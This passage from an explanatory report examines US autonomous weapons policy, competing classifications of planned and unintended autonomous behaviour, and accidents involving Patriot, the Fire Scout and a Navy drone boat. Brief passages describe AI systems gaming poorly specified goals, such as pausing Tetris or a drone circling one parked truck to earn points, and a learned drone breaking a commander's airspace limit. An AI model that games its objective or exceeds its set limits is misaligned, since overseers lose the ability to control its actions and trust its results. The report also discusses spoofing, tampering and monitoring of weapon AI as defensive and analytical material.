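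The 2023 text omits the old rule on lost links, but part of it survives through the definitions. If designers program a drone to pick new targets when its link drops, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior review unless another exemption applies. Every weapon under the directive must also complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator, and with no link it can only stop.

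The missing sentence still matters for unintended behaviour because the old rule required weapons to be designed not to attack unselected targets after losing contact, whatever the cause of the attack. The current exemption depends on whether anyone intends the weapon to work autonomously. A drone that releases a missile because of a coding error when it loses its signal has no intended autonomous mode, so the problem falls under the general duties to test weapons and minimise failures.

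Neither version of the directive specifies where an aircraft should fly when it loses contact. It may circle, return home or land, as long as the weapon follows the rules on attacks.

### Testing and protection against tampering

Under the 2023 directive, testers must repeatedly check a weapon's resistance to cyber-attack and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI in it with new data. If a weapon needs senior review, testers must also show before fielding that engineers could correct unintended behaviour in time. New or revised "operating states" need their own tests. For the patrol drone, one such state could be "link lost, returning home". If engineers change how the drone moves from one state to another, the whole system may need to be tested again.

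Hardware and software must have safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the consequences if the weapon attacks the wrong target or an unauthorised party interferes with it. The services must also design AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. These duties apply to semi-autonomous weapons too, so designers must protect the control link even when a weapon is exempt from senior review.

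The 2012 text referred here to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The new phrase is "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for deleting references to control, and an official answered that the change was for technical accuracy. The new phrase arguably describes tampering better, because an enemy who spoofs a drone's position can send it off course without controlling it.

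The revision also weakened the required assurance. Measures that had to "ensure" in 2012 that weapons worked as anticipated must now provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls this a softer requirement, but it is also more realistic, given the limits of testing.

Monitoring has to continue after a weapon is fielded, because its surroundings, its data or the way people use it may change. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Three of ten officials working on Pentagon AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The auditors were checking a separate set of guidelines. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and decision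 tools as well as weapons. The survey therefore doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, but it is a reason not to assume that the monitoring happens.

### A loitering munition sent to an area

The boundary can be hard to apply to a loitering munition. If the operator selects one radar on a screen, the munition is semi-autonomous. It is still semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular formation of tanks, even if the munition then chooses which tank to hit. But if the operator instructs it to attack any tank of a certain model, or any radar in a valley, the munition selects the target and is autonomous.

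The 2023 directive defined a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships, rather than a class or type of target. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision, because people had been confused about how much freedom a semi-autonomous weapon could have.

Restricting an autonomous weapon to a geographic area doesn't make it semi-autonomous, because autonomous weapons must already stay within the geographic limits their commanders intend. An operator who confines a munition to one valley limits the harm it can do but hasn't chosen a target.

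An operator might see six tanks in a field, select that formation and launch a munition that will search only the field. The directive allows homing munitions to count as semi-autonomous if tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The munition meets this condition if it arrives in four minutes. If it circles for two hours, the six tanks may leave and others may take their place. The directive sets no maximum flight time and no minimum probability, so two officials could reasonably disagree about how to classify the munition.

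A confirmation step would make the munition easier to classify. If it sends back a picture and waits for approval before each attack, the operator selects the target. If it also has a mode that attacks without waiting, the whole weapon counts as autonomous, even when nobody uses that mode. It still needs the review if a commander promises to use only the mode that waits for approval.

### The definition in the UN talks

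Governments began talks on lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, and an expert group now discusses them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. As of 2025, the group's working text describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify and/or select" a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. Like the directive, the text defines these weapons by function and sets no level of autonomy.

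The "and/or" in the UN definition could make it wider than the directive's. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify possible targets, provided that an operator selects them. Under the UN wording, a munition that identifies and attacks a target by itself might count as an autonomous weapon even if a person had selected that target beforehand. The definition could then cover some homing missiles and the Ukrainian drones whose software takes over near the end of the flight. It could be read more narrowly if steering towards a chosen object doesn't count as identifying it. Both definitions cover a munition set to attack any radar in a valley, because the munition identifies and selects the radar itself.

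The larger disagreement is about how to regulate weapons that meet the definition. Under the directive, officials may approve an autonomous weapon after review. Human Rights Watch wants bans on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control" and on autonomous weapons that target people, with rules for the rest. In 2023, it counted more than 70 countries in favour of a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. The United States preferred voluntary commitments and has repeatedly objected to the word "control".

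The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 produced no binding rules, Mother Jones reported. The working definition therefore binds no country, and negotiators can still change it.

### Whether unintended autonomy counts

Both definitions of an autonomous weapon use the word "can", which describes an ability regardless of intent. Read literally, they might include a drone with a coding error that lets it fire at targets no operator selected. That reading would make the category almost useless, because nobody can prove that an armed drone has no such error.

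Directive 3000.09 defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to attack only what an operator selects, so a drone built for that purpose remains semi-autonomous even when it goes wrong. The exemption from senior review also refers to intended modes of operation. In practice, unintended autonomy therefore counts as a "failure" and does not place a weapon in the autonomous category.

Classifying a weapon by the functions its designers planned is sensible for a rule that officials must apply before the weapon goes into service, because they can list those functions but not every way the weapon might fail. The drawback is that a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review even if a likely fault would make it attack on its own, so that fault has to be found in ordinary testing.

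The UN text is less clear because its definition has no matching category based on intention. It most naturally covers abilities that somebody built into the weapon. Human Rights Watch's phrase "by their nature" would more clearly exclude a one-off malfunction. A drone that loses its link and drifts into a hillside falls outside all these definitions because it has not selected a target.

### Attempts to change the policy

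The Pentagon does not appear to have replaced the 2023 directive in 2025. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update by 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions are still the latest available. The Pentagon may have changed the directive without publishing the new text, since it approved its new targeting doctrine that April without announcing it.

The order leaves fairly open whether the updated definition will be looser or stricter. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". A client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reasonably suggests that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

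Tan favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over rebuilding them. CSIS's proposal to cover software that assigns targets to many drones at once fits that approach, because it addresses an ambiguity in the directive. The directive defines an operator as a person, so drones that attack targets chosen by a program are not attacking targets an operator selected. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and an official might decide that a planning program at headquarters is not one. The revised text could resolve this by counting such software as part of the weapon.

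In 2023, Human Rights Watch proposed a larger change. Besides the bans, it asked for open reviews, limits on waivers and a policy for the whole government, because the directive doesn't bind the CIA. The Pentagon's plans have since moved in the opposite direction. According to NDTV, the new targeting doctrine says American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" to keep up with the speed of war and with their adversaries.

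A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's exemptions for supervised defensive weapons that do both, unless the official meant to exclude weapons that follow older, hand-written rules. Under the directive, a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous whether its software learned from examples or follows fixed instructions.

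## Schemes that separate planned from unintended autonomous behaviour

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by their intended functions and treats any other autonomous behaviour as a failure. Jeffrey Caton's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the Strategic Studies Institute of the U.S. Army War College, proposes considering intended and unintended autonomous behaviour together. The views in the paper are his own.

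### Planned and unintentional autonomy

Caton describes autonomy as a relationship between a system and its operator that varies with the mission, rather than a fixed property of the machine. He disputes a rule in the Pentagon's 2013 roadmap for unmanned systems that an aircraft can't be autonomous and under remote control at the same time. An operator may steer the camera remotely while the autopilot flies the aircraft. The patrol drone spends much of its flight in this state, so the rule doesn't fit it.

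Like the Defense Science Board, he wants the Pentagon to look at a system's functions, which change during a mission, instead of sorting whole systems into categories of autonomy. He goes further than the Board by asking planners to identify when they intend the machine to function autonomously, and how and when it could do so unintentionally. He gives three causes of unintentional autonomy: "normal malfunction, interference, or attack by adversary on the system or its links".

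Caton separates autonomous operation by design from autonomous operation that follows a fault or a hostile act. He mentions these causes only in a bracketed phrase, doesn't define them, and gives an example only of malfunction, in which an automated convoy vehicle runs out of control and injures someone. The directive doesn't apply to that vehicle because it is unarmed, even though a stray weapon could do similar harm. Caton wanted the next version to cover unarmed vehicles that could do damage if they malfunctioned or lost their link, but the 2023 revision still leaves them out.

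His wording also leaves open whether "interference" has to come from an enemy. If it does, the scheme has no place for a friendly radar that swamps the link. He omits human error, which the directive lists as a cause of failure. If an operator presses the wrong key and switches the patrol drone from manual steering to its automatic route, the drone navigates by itself without anyone intending it, although nothing has broken and no outsider has interfered.

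Unintentional autonomy is a contradiction under the Board's 2012 definition, which requires autonomy to be delegated. Caton recommends the Board's account, but he also quotes a NATO report that defines "autonomous functioning" without mentioning intention. By that definition, a system functions autonomously if it can complete a task without human intervention, through behaviour that results from its programming and its surroundings. A drone that a coding error sends to the wrong town meets this definition because it is still navigating, but a drone that the wind carries there after its autopilot fails does not, because it isn't performing any task. Caton's scheme works better with the NATO definition, but it then needs a separate category for machines that are simply out of control.

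His most useful recommendation is that designers provide fail-safe modes for every segment of a mission, including those in which a person is meant to be in control. Designers will plan for a lost link during the long automatic patrol, but they may overlook the minute in which a pilot lands the drone by hand. If they do, and the radio fails 20 metres above the runway, the drone will have no instructions to follow.

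Caton offers CNAS's three dimensions and the Board's framework as models for the Pentagon to consider. Neither has a separate category for unintentional operation, so one would have to be added.

### Complexity, consequences and a clever enemy

Two years earlier, in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013) had sorted official worries about autonomy under three other headings. They worked for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, but MITRE paid for the report itself, and it doesn't represent government policy. They reviewed more than 100 plans and roadmaps from the armed forces and other federal agencies, of which only 14 discussed autonomy in any depth. Those 14 include the Defense Science Board's 2012 report and the first version of Directive 3000.09, so the survey's agreement with either document isn't independent support for it.

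"Unmanaged complexity" covers machines with more possible states than anyone can test, especially those whose parts affect one another. Learning makes the problem worse, because testers can't check behaviour that the machine hasn't yet acquired. The category also includes brittleness, which Grabowski and Rajkowski point out is an unintended result of the assumptions and trade-offs designers make to get a machine working at all.

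"Unintended consequences" is a looser group that includes confusion about where a self-directing machine belongs in the chain of command, legal liability for accidents, the ethics of arming such machines, and complacency. Operators pay less attention to a machine that rarely needs them, so they get worse at catching its mistakes. Grabowski and Rajkowski suggest giving the monitoring equipment some autonomy too, so that it can alert the operator to danger. That might help, but the operator could become just as complacent about the alerts.

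The "smart adversary" may infect a system with malicious software, tamper with its parts before delivery, seize control of it or exploit gaps in what it can do. The same group includes rivals who field autonomous systems without testing them properly, a risk that has little to do with how one's own systems behave.

These headings work better for listing concerns than for classifying events, because one collision could fall under all three. Sample events show how the headings compare with the causes Caton named. The placements are judgements, since none of the three authors worked through such cases.

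| Event | Caton | Grabowski and Rajkowski |
|---|---|---|
| A cracked control surface turns the drone off course | Malfunction | No clear heading |
| A friendly radar swamps the link | Interference, on the broader reading | No clear heading |
| An enemy hacks the autopilot | Attack | Smart adversary |
| Image software fails in unfamiliar terrain | Malfunction, if a design weakness counts | Unmanaged complexity |
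| An enemy exploits a routine that works as built | No clear cause | Smart adversary |

Caton's causes would be more useful to an accident investigator because they can describe a broken part or an accidental disturbance. The MITRE headings cover enemies who deceive the machine without damaging it, so they would be more useful to a designer.

### The Air Force study of unintended behaviour

In 2020 the USAF Scientific Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the Air Force, studied the problem in *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (2020). The study's terms of reference describe the service as being in the early stages of a shift to far greater use of autonomous systems. Board members discussed the results that November, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Scientific Advisory Board to Wrap Up 2020 Studies* (2020), which called the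 analysis "secretive".

Some of the advice given to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board is public, including a February 2020 briefing by Heather Wojton and Daniel Porter of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation. The remedies in *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (Wojton and Porter, 2020) are their own recommendations, and the board may not have adopted them all.

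They argue that the best defence against unintended behaviour is being able to predict correctly what a system will do in untested situations. Testers can't do this with a black box, a system whose inner workings they can't see. For example, a vehicle that is supposed to stay on the road may turn back at the edge because the ground rises there, while testers think it is reacting to the contrast between the road and the ground beside it. If every test road has both features, the testers will never notice their mistake, and the vehicle may drive off the first road that has a clear edge but no kerb.

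Simulator testing can miss the same kind of mistake. In another example from Wojton and Porter, the software assesses a threat partly by the angle of a gun barrel, but the simulation never changes that angle. Even if the simulated sensors are perfectly realistic, the test won't show how the angle affects the software's decision.

Many of the proposed remedies apply during design and testing, before a system enters service. One is to work out a model of how the system makes decisions, then look for tests that could prove the model wrong. This is easier if designers build the software from separate modules, each with an output that testers can check. A single large network trained entirely on examples needs far more test data. Designers should also include equipment that records the system's internal decisions throughout its life, not just its movements during trials.

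Wojton and Porter divide a machine's decisions into setting goals, perceiving the situation and choosing a procedure. Records that use these categories would help after an accident. If a patrol drone turns up over the wrong road, for example, it may have been pursuing the wrong goal, misjudged its position or chosen the wrong turn. An engineer who knows only that the drone malfunctioned can't tell which of these to fix.

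The same recording equipment makes remedies possible while the system is operating. A monitor can keep the machine within safe bounds, keep a human supervisor informed and look for signs of an attack. For example, if the drone's calculated position jumped five kilometres in a second, the monitor could reject it. However, the monitor can enforce only the limits that somebody thought to set. An enemy who got into the records would also learn a great deal about the drone, so Wojton and Porter want the data stored and transmitted securely.

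They also propose releasing autonomy in stages. An armed force would first field one limited ability under human supervision and collect data on it, and only then allow riskier tasks or less supervision. For software that changes after fielding, they suggest dividing the work into levels, as in aircraft maintenance. Troops would run quick checks, specialists would recertify particular components, and a depot would install and test upgrades for the whole fleet.

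Wojton and Porter doubted that individual machines would soon learn much while in use. OpenAI Five, a program that beat world champions at a video game, had needed so much practice that the planned fleet of F-35s would have to fly for about 200 years to match it. The comparison covers only real flying, so better simulators and learning methods would weaken it. Their more durable point is that continued learning changes a machine, so its old certificate may no longer apply.

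They also warn against blaming all unintended behaviour on "emergence", the appearance of patterns in a group that aren't visible in its individual members, because some of it is just bad design. But Caton's causes also don't cover real emergence. For example, two drones might each avoid obstacles correctly and still dodge back and forth in front of each other until one runs out of fuel. Neither has malfunctioned in any ordinary sense, and testing each drone alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

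### Whose intention counts

A scheme that classifies behaviour by intention has to specify whose intention counts. Suppose the patrol drone's designers gave it a mode for following a moving truck. The commander orders that the drone stay over the road because a border runs nearby. The operator, who hasn't heard about the order, switches on the mode, and the drone follows a truck across the border. The designers planned this behaviour and the operator wanted it, but the commander had forbidden it.

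Caton asks when a mission plan calls for autonomy, which suggests that the planner or commander decides which autonomous behaviour counts as planned. On that reading the border crossing was unintended, but it happened because an order never reached the operator, a cause that isn't on Caton's list. The directive's definition of failure refers to what people "intended or designed", which gives neither the designer nor the commander priority. The 2012 definition of an unintended engagement, which Caton quotes, also drew on more than one person's intent. It used the operators' intentions to identify the targets and the commander's intent to help limit collateral damage.

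Recording all three intentions is better than choosing one for every purpose. The commander's intention matters most for judging whether the mission went wrong, because the commander is responsible for how the unit uses the drone. An engineer can use the designers' intention to judge whether the drone needs repair, which it doesn't in this case. The operator's expectations show whether the unit has a problem with training or with passing on orders.

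### When an enemy triggers a planned response

The 2013 MITRE survey contains a good test of any scheme that separates planned from unintended behaviour. The Pentagon's research agency was then funding an unmanned vessel that could track submarines for months, through shipping lanes and into harbours. Grabowski and Rajkowski ask whether a submarine captain who realised that the vessel was autonomous could lure it into a crowded shipping lane to cause an incident.

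The vessel would be following the submarine, as its designers intended. Nobody would have damaged it, jammed it or altered its software, so the captain's trick is not an attack "on the system or its links". It resembles what Scharre lists as a cause of failure called behavioral hacking. But if the vessel hit a fishing boat, it would be odd to record the collision simply as a planned function.

The sensible solution is to record separately whether people planned the behaviour and what triggered it. The vessel performed a planned function that an enemy exploited, and so does the patrol drone when an enemy jams it and it flies home as designed. Readers of a record marked only "planned" would not learn that an enemy can clear the road of drones with a jammer, and readers of one marked only "attack" might think the drone's response was at fault.

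### Learned behaviour and badly chosen goals

Learning makes it harder to define "planned". A Pentagon research programme covered in Grabowski and Rajkowski's survey defined autonomy as the ability to respond, within limits, to situations that designers had neither programmed nor anticipated. Under that definition, the buyer is paying for behaviour that no one specified.

Wojton and Porter illustrate this with AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They cite its 37th move in the second game as unexpected behaviour that wasn't bad, and its loss in the fourth game as unintended behaviour. Nobody had programmed the particular moves in either game, but the program was meant to win. Whether its play was "planned" therefore depends on whether the question is about single moves or the goal.

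For learned behaviour, it makes more sense to ask whether the machine pursued the goal people gave it and stayed within the limits they set. If the patrol drone learns to approach a road from the direction of the sun so that drivers don't notice it, nobody chose the tactic, but it suits the task. If it learns to save fuel by crossing airspace that the commander has closed, it has broken a limit. In some cases the drone will still do something unwanted without breaking a stated limit, because nobody foresaw the need for one.

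Unintended behaviour may also come from a poorly specified goal. Wojton and Porter mention programs that learned to pause the game of Tetris to avoid losing. A drone that earned points for every minute a truck was on camera might likewise learn to circle one parked truck all day and ignore a convoy, even if its perception and choice of procedure were excellent.

This behaviour belongs with functions that work as built but produce a result nobody wanted. It is hardly a malfunction, since nothing needs repair, and whoever wrote the goal did not plan it. The remedy is to choose training goals and test the results more carefully. At least one widely reported example of such a failure was false, because the Air Force simulation it described never took place. However, as a commentator argued in War on the Rocks, novel and dangerous behaviour is still a real concern for people who test new weapons.

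### Judging behaviour instead of intention

One way to avoid these difficulties is to disregard intention altogether. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that oversight should rest on "technical behavior—not system intent". Elsewhere they ask, more mildly, that rules reflect how systems behave and not just what people intended.

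One proposal would apply stricter oversight to a military system that meets two criteria. First, the system must depend on machine learning or similar methods that bring particular risks, such as misidentifying targets or getting worse after deployment. Second, at least one capability that needs those methods must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a human. A planning program at headquarters could therefore qualify even though it does not fire weapons.

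The case against relying on labels is convincing. A loitering munition may switch between human approval and attacking on its own, and a commander who is short of time may accept whatever a program recommends, so the label "human in the loop" is weak evidence of who is deciding. Makers can also easily declare an intention, yet under Directive 3000.09 that declaration can spare a weapon senior review. A test that counted wrong attacks would expose a likely fault whatever the makers had intended.

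Simmons-Edler and colleagues want performance tests for each task, trials in unfamiliar conditions, investigations of failures and monitoring after deployment. One of their examples is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. The number of such mistakes is much more useful to an official deciding whether to approve the weapon than an assurance about what the weapon is meant to do.

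The first of Simmons-Edler and colleagues' criteria concerns how engineers built the system rather than how it behaves. If two drones attacked the wrong truck equally often, only the one that used machine learning would get the stricter oversight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reply in effect that older weapons such as the Harpy behave predictably. That may be true of a simple radar seeker, but conventional software can also surprise people, as it did the F-22 crews at the International Date Line.

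The best reason to separate planned from unintended behaviour is that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether anything has gone wrong. Suppose two patrol drones turn round over the same road and fly back to base. One has lost its link and is following its instructions. The other still has its link, but a software fault has deleted its route. Their tracks are identical, but only the second drone needs repair, and an investigator can't tell which one that is without knowing each drone's instructions.

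Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely on such standards when they describe failure, drift and degraded performance. They could fairly answer that some standards don't depend on anyone's plans, since drone software that labels a civilian truck as a tank is wrong whatever its designers intended. But facts alone don't determine whether the drone should have been looking for tanks, or what it should have done when it wasn't sure.

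Behavioural tests also cover only the conditions that testers have tried. Good results in forest and desert do not show how a system will perform in snow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prioritise real-world performance over understanding how a model reaches its decisions, because methods for interpreting complex models are still poorly standardised. Wojton and Porter hold that without such understanding nobody can safely predict behaviour in new conditions. CNAS (2025) also lists the difficulty of explaining a system's choices, and the system's sensitivity to training data, among the special problems of military AI. Wojton and Porter are right about the limits of testing, but if nobody can yet explain a model reliably, measured performance may be the best evidence available.

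The disagreement narrows if "intention" means a written record made before the mission instead of what somebody had in mind. The record would list the functions people delegated, the limits on each and the planned responses to faults. Investigators could compare the machine's behaviour with it, and nobody could redefine the intention after an accident. Measured behaviour should still decide how much scrutiny a system gets, since a drone that misidentifies one truck in five needs attention however carefully its makers described its purpose. Behavioural standards are also a check on records that permit too much. If a commander authorised a drone to attack any vehicle in a valley, almost every shot there would count as planned, including one at an ambulance.

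## Three failures without an enemy attack

Investigators need to know what a machine did and what the people near it could see before they can compare its behaviour with a written record of what people had delegated to it. The accidents described here happened in 2003, 2010 and 2025. No enemy jammed, spoofed or hacked the machines, so the causes should be easier to find.

The 2003 accidents involved Patriot, a crewed American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Although Patriot isn't unmanned, this section includes it because its software can launch a missile without a human command, and because the Defense Science Board and CNAS both drew on it in their work on autonomy.

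### Patriot's automatic mode

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a first-hand account of the Army's response. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. In 1992 he had warned the Army about automatic operation, so he had some interest in showing that he was right.

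In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks automatic firing suited Safeguard because commanders in a nuclear war would accept very high risks. Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and the software is more likely to misidentify what it detects. Early studies found its rules too brittle for use against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

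That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war confident and began to rely on automatic mode.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In 2003, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Such a missile would have threatened the unit, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Operators were supposed to add outside information to the software's classification. But the Army had taught them to trust the system without question, and Hawley says they did as they had been trained. He doesn't explain why the software mistook an aircraft for a missile, or say outright which mode the unit was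 using.

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but ordered units to put their launchers on standby, which prevented the launchers from firing.

| Mode | Launchers | What happens if the software reports a target and nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No launch |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Launch |

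The precaution should have reduced what Scharre calls damage potential, since a faulty classification could no longer cause a launch by itself. But it left the launcher setting as the only barrier. Electromagnetic interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker then found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

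An Army board of inquiry concluded that the evidence available after launch was enough for the director to stop the engagement, and recommended a reprimand because he hadn't. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft. Both may be right about the evidence, which could have been on the screens without being obvious to people who had learned to believe the system and had very little time.

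Both shootdowns are best described as a planned function working as built but producing a result nobody wanted. People had delegated classification to the software, and in the second case they had also delegated the launch. The software acted on a wrong classification in one case and a false track in the other, and Hawley reports no broken part in either. One could reasonably call the false track unplanned behaviour, because nobody designed the radar to report missiles that weren't there, but the launch that followed was what automatic mode was for.

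Patriot's level would have given little warning of the Tornado shootdown, because level 6 doesn't indicate how often the software confuses aircraft with missiles. Safeguard could have had the same level, yet Hawley considers automatic firing acceptable for Safeguard and unwise for Patriot. The environmental axis in ALFUS would have been more useful, since it at least covers how hard it is to tell objects apart.

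The F/A-18 incident is a better case for levels. With the launchers on standby, Patriot behaved much like a level 5 system, because nothing would fire until a person acted. The order to make them ready turned it into a level 6 system when a target was already on the screen. If the director had known the batteries' current level, he would probably have realised that his order amounted to permission to fire. A single rating for all Patriot systems wouldn't have helped him, because they can operate in either mode.

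### Supervision and training

Hawley's main finding is that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating one by hand, and the Army hadn't prepared crews for it. Major General Michael Vane, whose question prompted the laboratory's investigation, described the job as almost a full day of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Operators have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. When something unusual happens, they first have to work out what the system has been doing, and their rarely used skills may have faded.

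Automation therefore often requires more training, although armies tend to expect the opposite. After the 1991 war, the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. The board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. Crews learned to carry out procedures quickly, which prepared them poorly for noticing when the computer was wrong. In Hawley's view, they became brittle in the same way as the software.

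He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. This is a serious problem for any scale that infers the operator's role from the system's design. Two Patriot units in automatic mode have the same level on paper, even if only one has a crew that can recognise a bad track in time to use its veto. Officials can also claim to meet the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control", which had no clear definition, when little more than "a warm body" sits at the controls.

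The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. But according to Hawley, as of 2017 it hadn't substantially lengthened training, and soldiers still changed jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred during tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

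More training may not be enough. Hawley recommends difficult practice cases and trust that grows with experience, but he also writes that people are very poor at supervisory control and that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this job. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which a person is most needed are hard to rehearse. He thinks the Defense Science Board's 2012 report, which he otherwise admires, underestimates these difficulties. If he is right, reallocating tasks between people and computers on a chart, as the Board suggested, won't be enough unless someone checks that the people can do the tasks assigned to them.

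Removing the automation isn't a general solution either. After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific approval. That protected friendly aircraft, but there often isn't time to get approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. Patriot units fired nothing more in that war, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each shot.

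Hawley's evidence that the shootdowns were predictable is fairly good. He recalls a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team telling him that his 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in the war. He claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make, not when or how often. He counts the shootdowns as two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in 2003, or 18 per cent. But he also says the software had mistaken the Tornado for a different kind of missile, so that shootdown may not belong in the count. Eleven cases are also too few to establish an error rate.

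### The Fire Scout's missed return

On 2 August 2010, the Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter built by Northrop Grumman, at its Patuxent River air station in Maryland. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the helicopter was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over a nearby airfield. The Navy had therefore delegated flying and navigating to the machine. It had also delegated a response to failure, which was to return to base and land if the link dropped.

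The Navy told FlightGlobal (2010) that the ground operators lost contact with the helicopter about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter didn't turn back. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reported that it flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted zone around Washington. It was then about 40 miles from the city.

The operators could no longer steer the helicopter from their station. They switched to another ground control station, restored the link and ordered it to land. This took about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept it. At its average speed of roughly 46 miles an hour, the helicopter would have needed about another 50 minutes to reach Washington if it had been heading straight there. Nobody reported a conflict with a crewed aircraft.

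The Navy blamed the failure of the lost-link program on a "software anomaly that allowed the aircraft not to follow its preprogrammed flight procedures". This explanation doesn't cover why the link dropped, what set off the anomaly or why the helicopter flew north-west. The Navy said it had identified the problem and written a correction, and it restricted flights in the meantime, but it hadn't finished its investigation.

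The software may not have been the only cause. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) also mentioned an "unfortunate user action", citing a Navy captain's statement to Aviation Week. The statement FlightGlobal quoted doesn't mention a user's mistake. If an operator had entered the wrong return point, the helicopter might have flown there as instructed, which would be a planned function with an unwanted result. But the Navy's wording suggests it didn't follow its instructions.

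On the available evidence, the helicopter therefore did something that nobody planned. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a navy commander as saying of the programmed return, "That did not happen as planned." The helicopter still held its height and kept flying, so recording only a "malfunction" would hide the fact that one function failed while another carried the aircraft into restricted airspace.

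An autonomy level would probably have given false reassurance about the Fire Scout. Its programmed return could have qualified it for the third level on the Pentagon's 2005 scale despite the software error. The Defense Science Board's later confidence in automatic return to base may have been justified for unmanned aircraft in general, but it did not guarantee that a particular version of the Fire Scout's software would work.

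Autonomy levels would have given one useful hint about where a drone might end up after losing its link. A drone that needs constant steering will often crash nearby, while one that can fly by itself may travel a long way in the wrong direction. Someone who knew that the Fire Scout could hold height and course without commands might have planned for a failure far from the airfield. To find out whether it would come home, testers would have had to cut the link under many different conditions. The Navy noted that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but that total doesn't measure how often the link had dropped or how often the helicopter had then returned.

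### A drone boat under tow

On 23 June 2025, the Navy was preparing to test drone boats in a harbour on the California coast. A support boat was towing one of them out to sea when the drone accelerated past it and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Others rescued him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident and gave the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

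The Navy didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command, and its finding doesn't mention autonomy software. The claim that the software became active too early comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage that appears in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

In Manson's account, the drone was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris. During the tow, the engine was supposed to stay in neutral and the autonomy mode off until the boat was far enough out to sea, so people hadn't yet delegated any driving to the machine.

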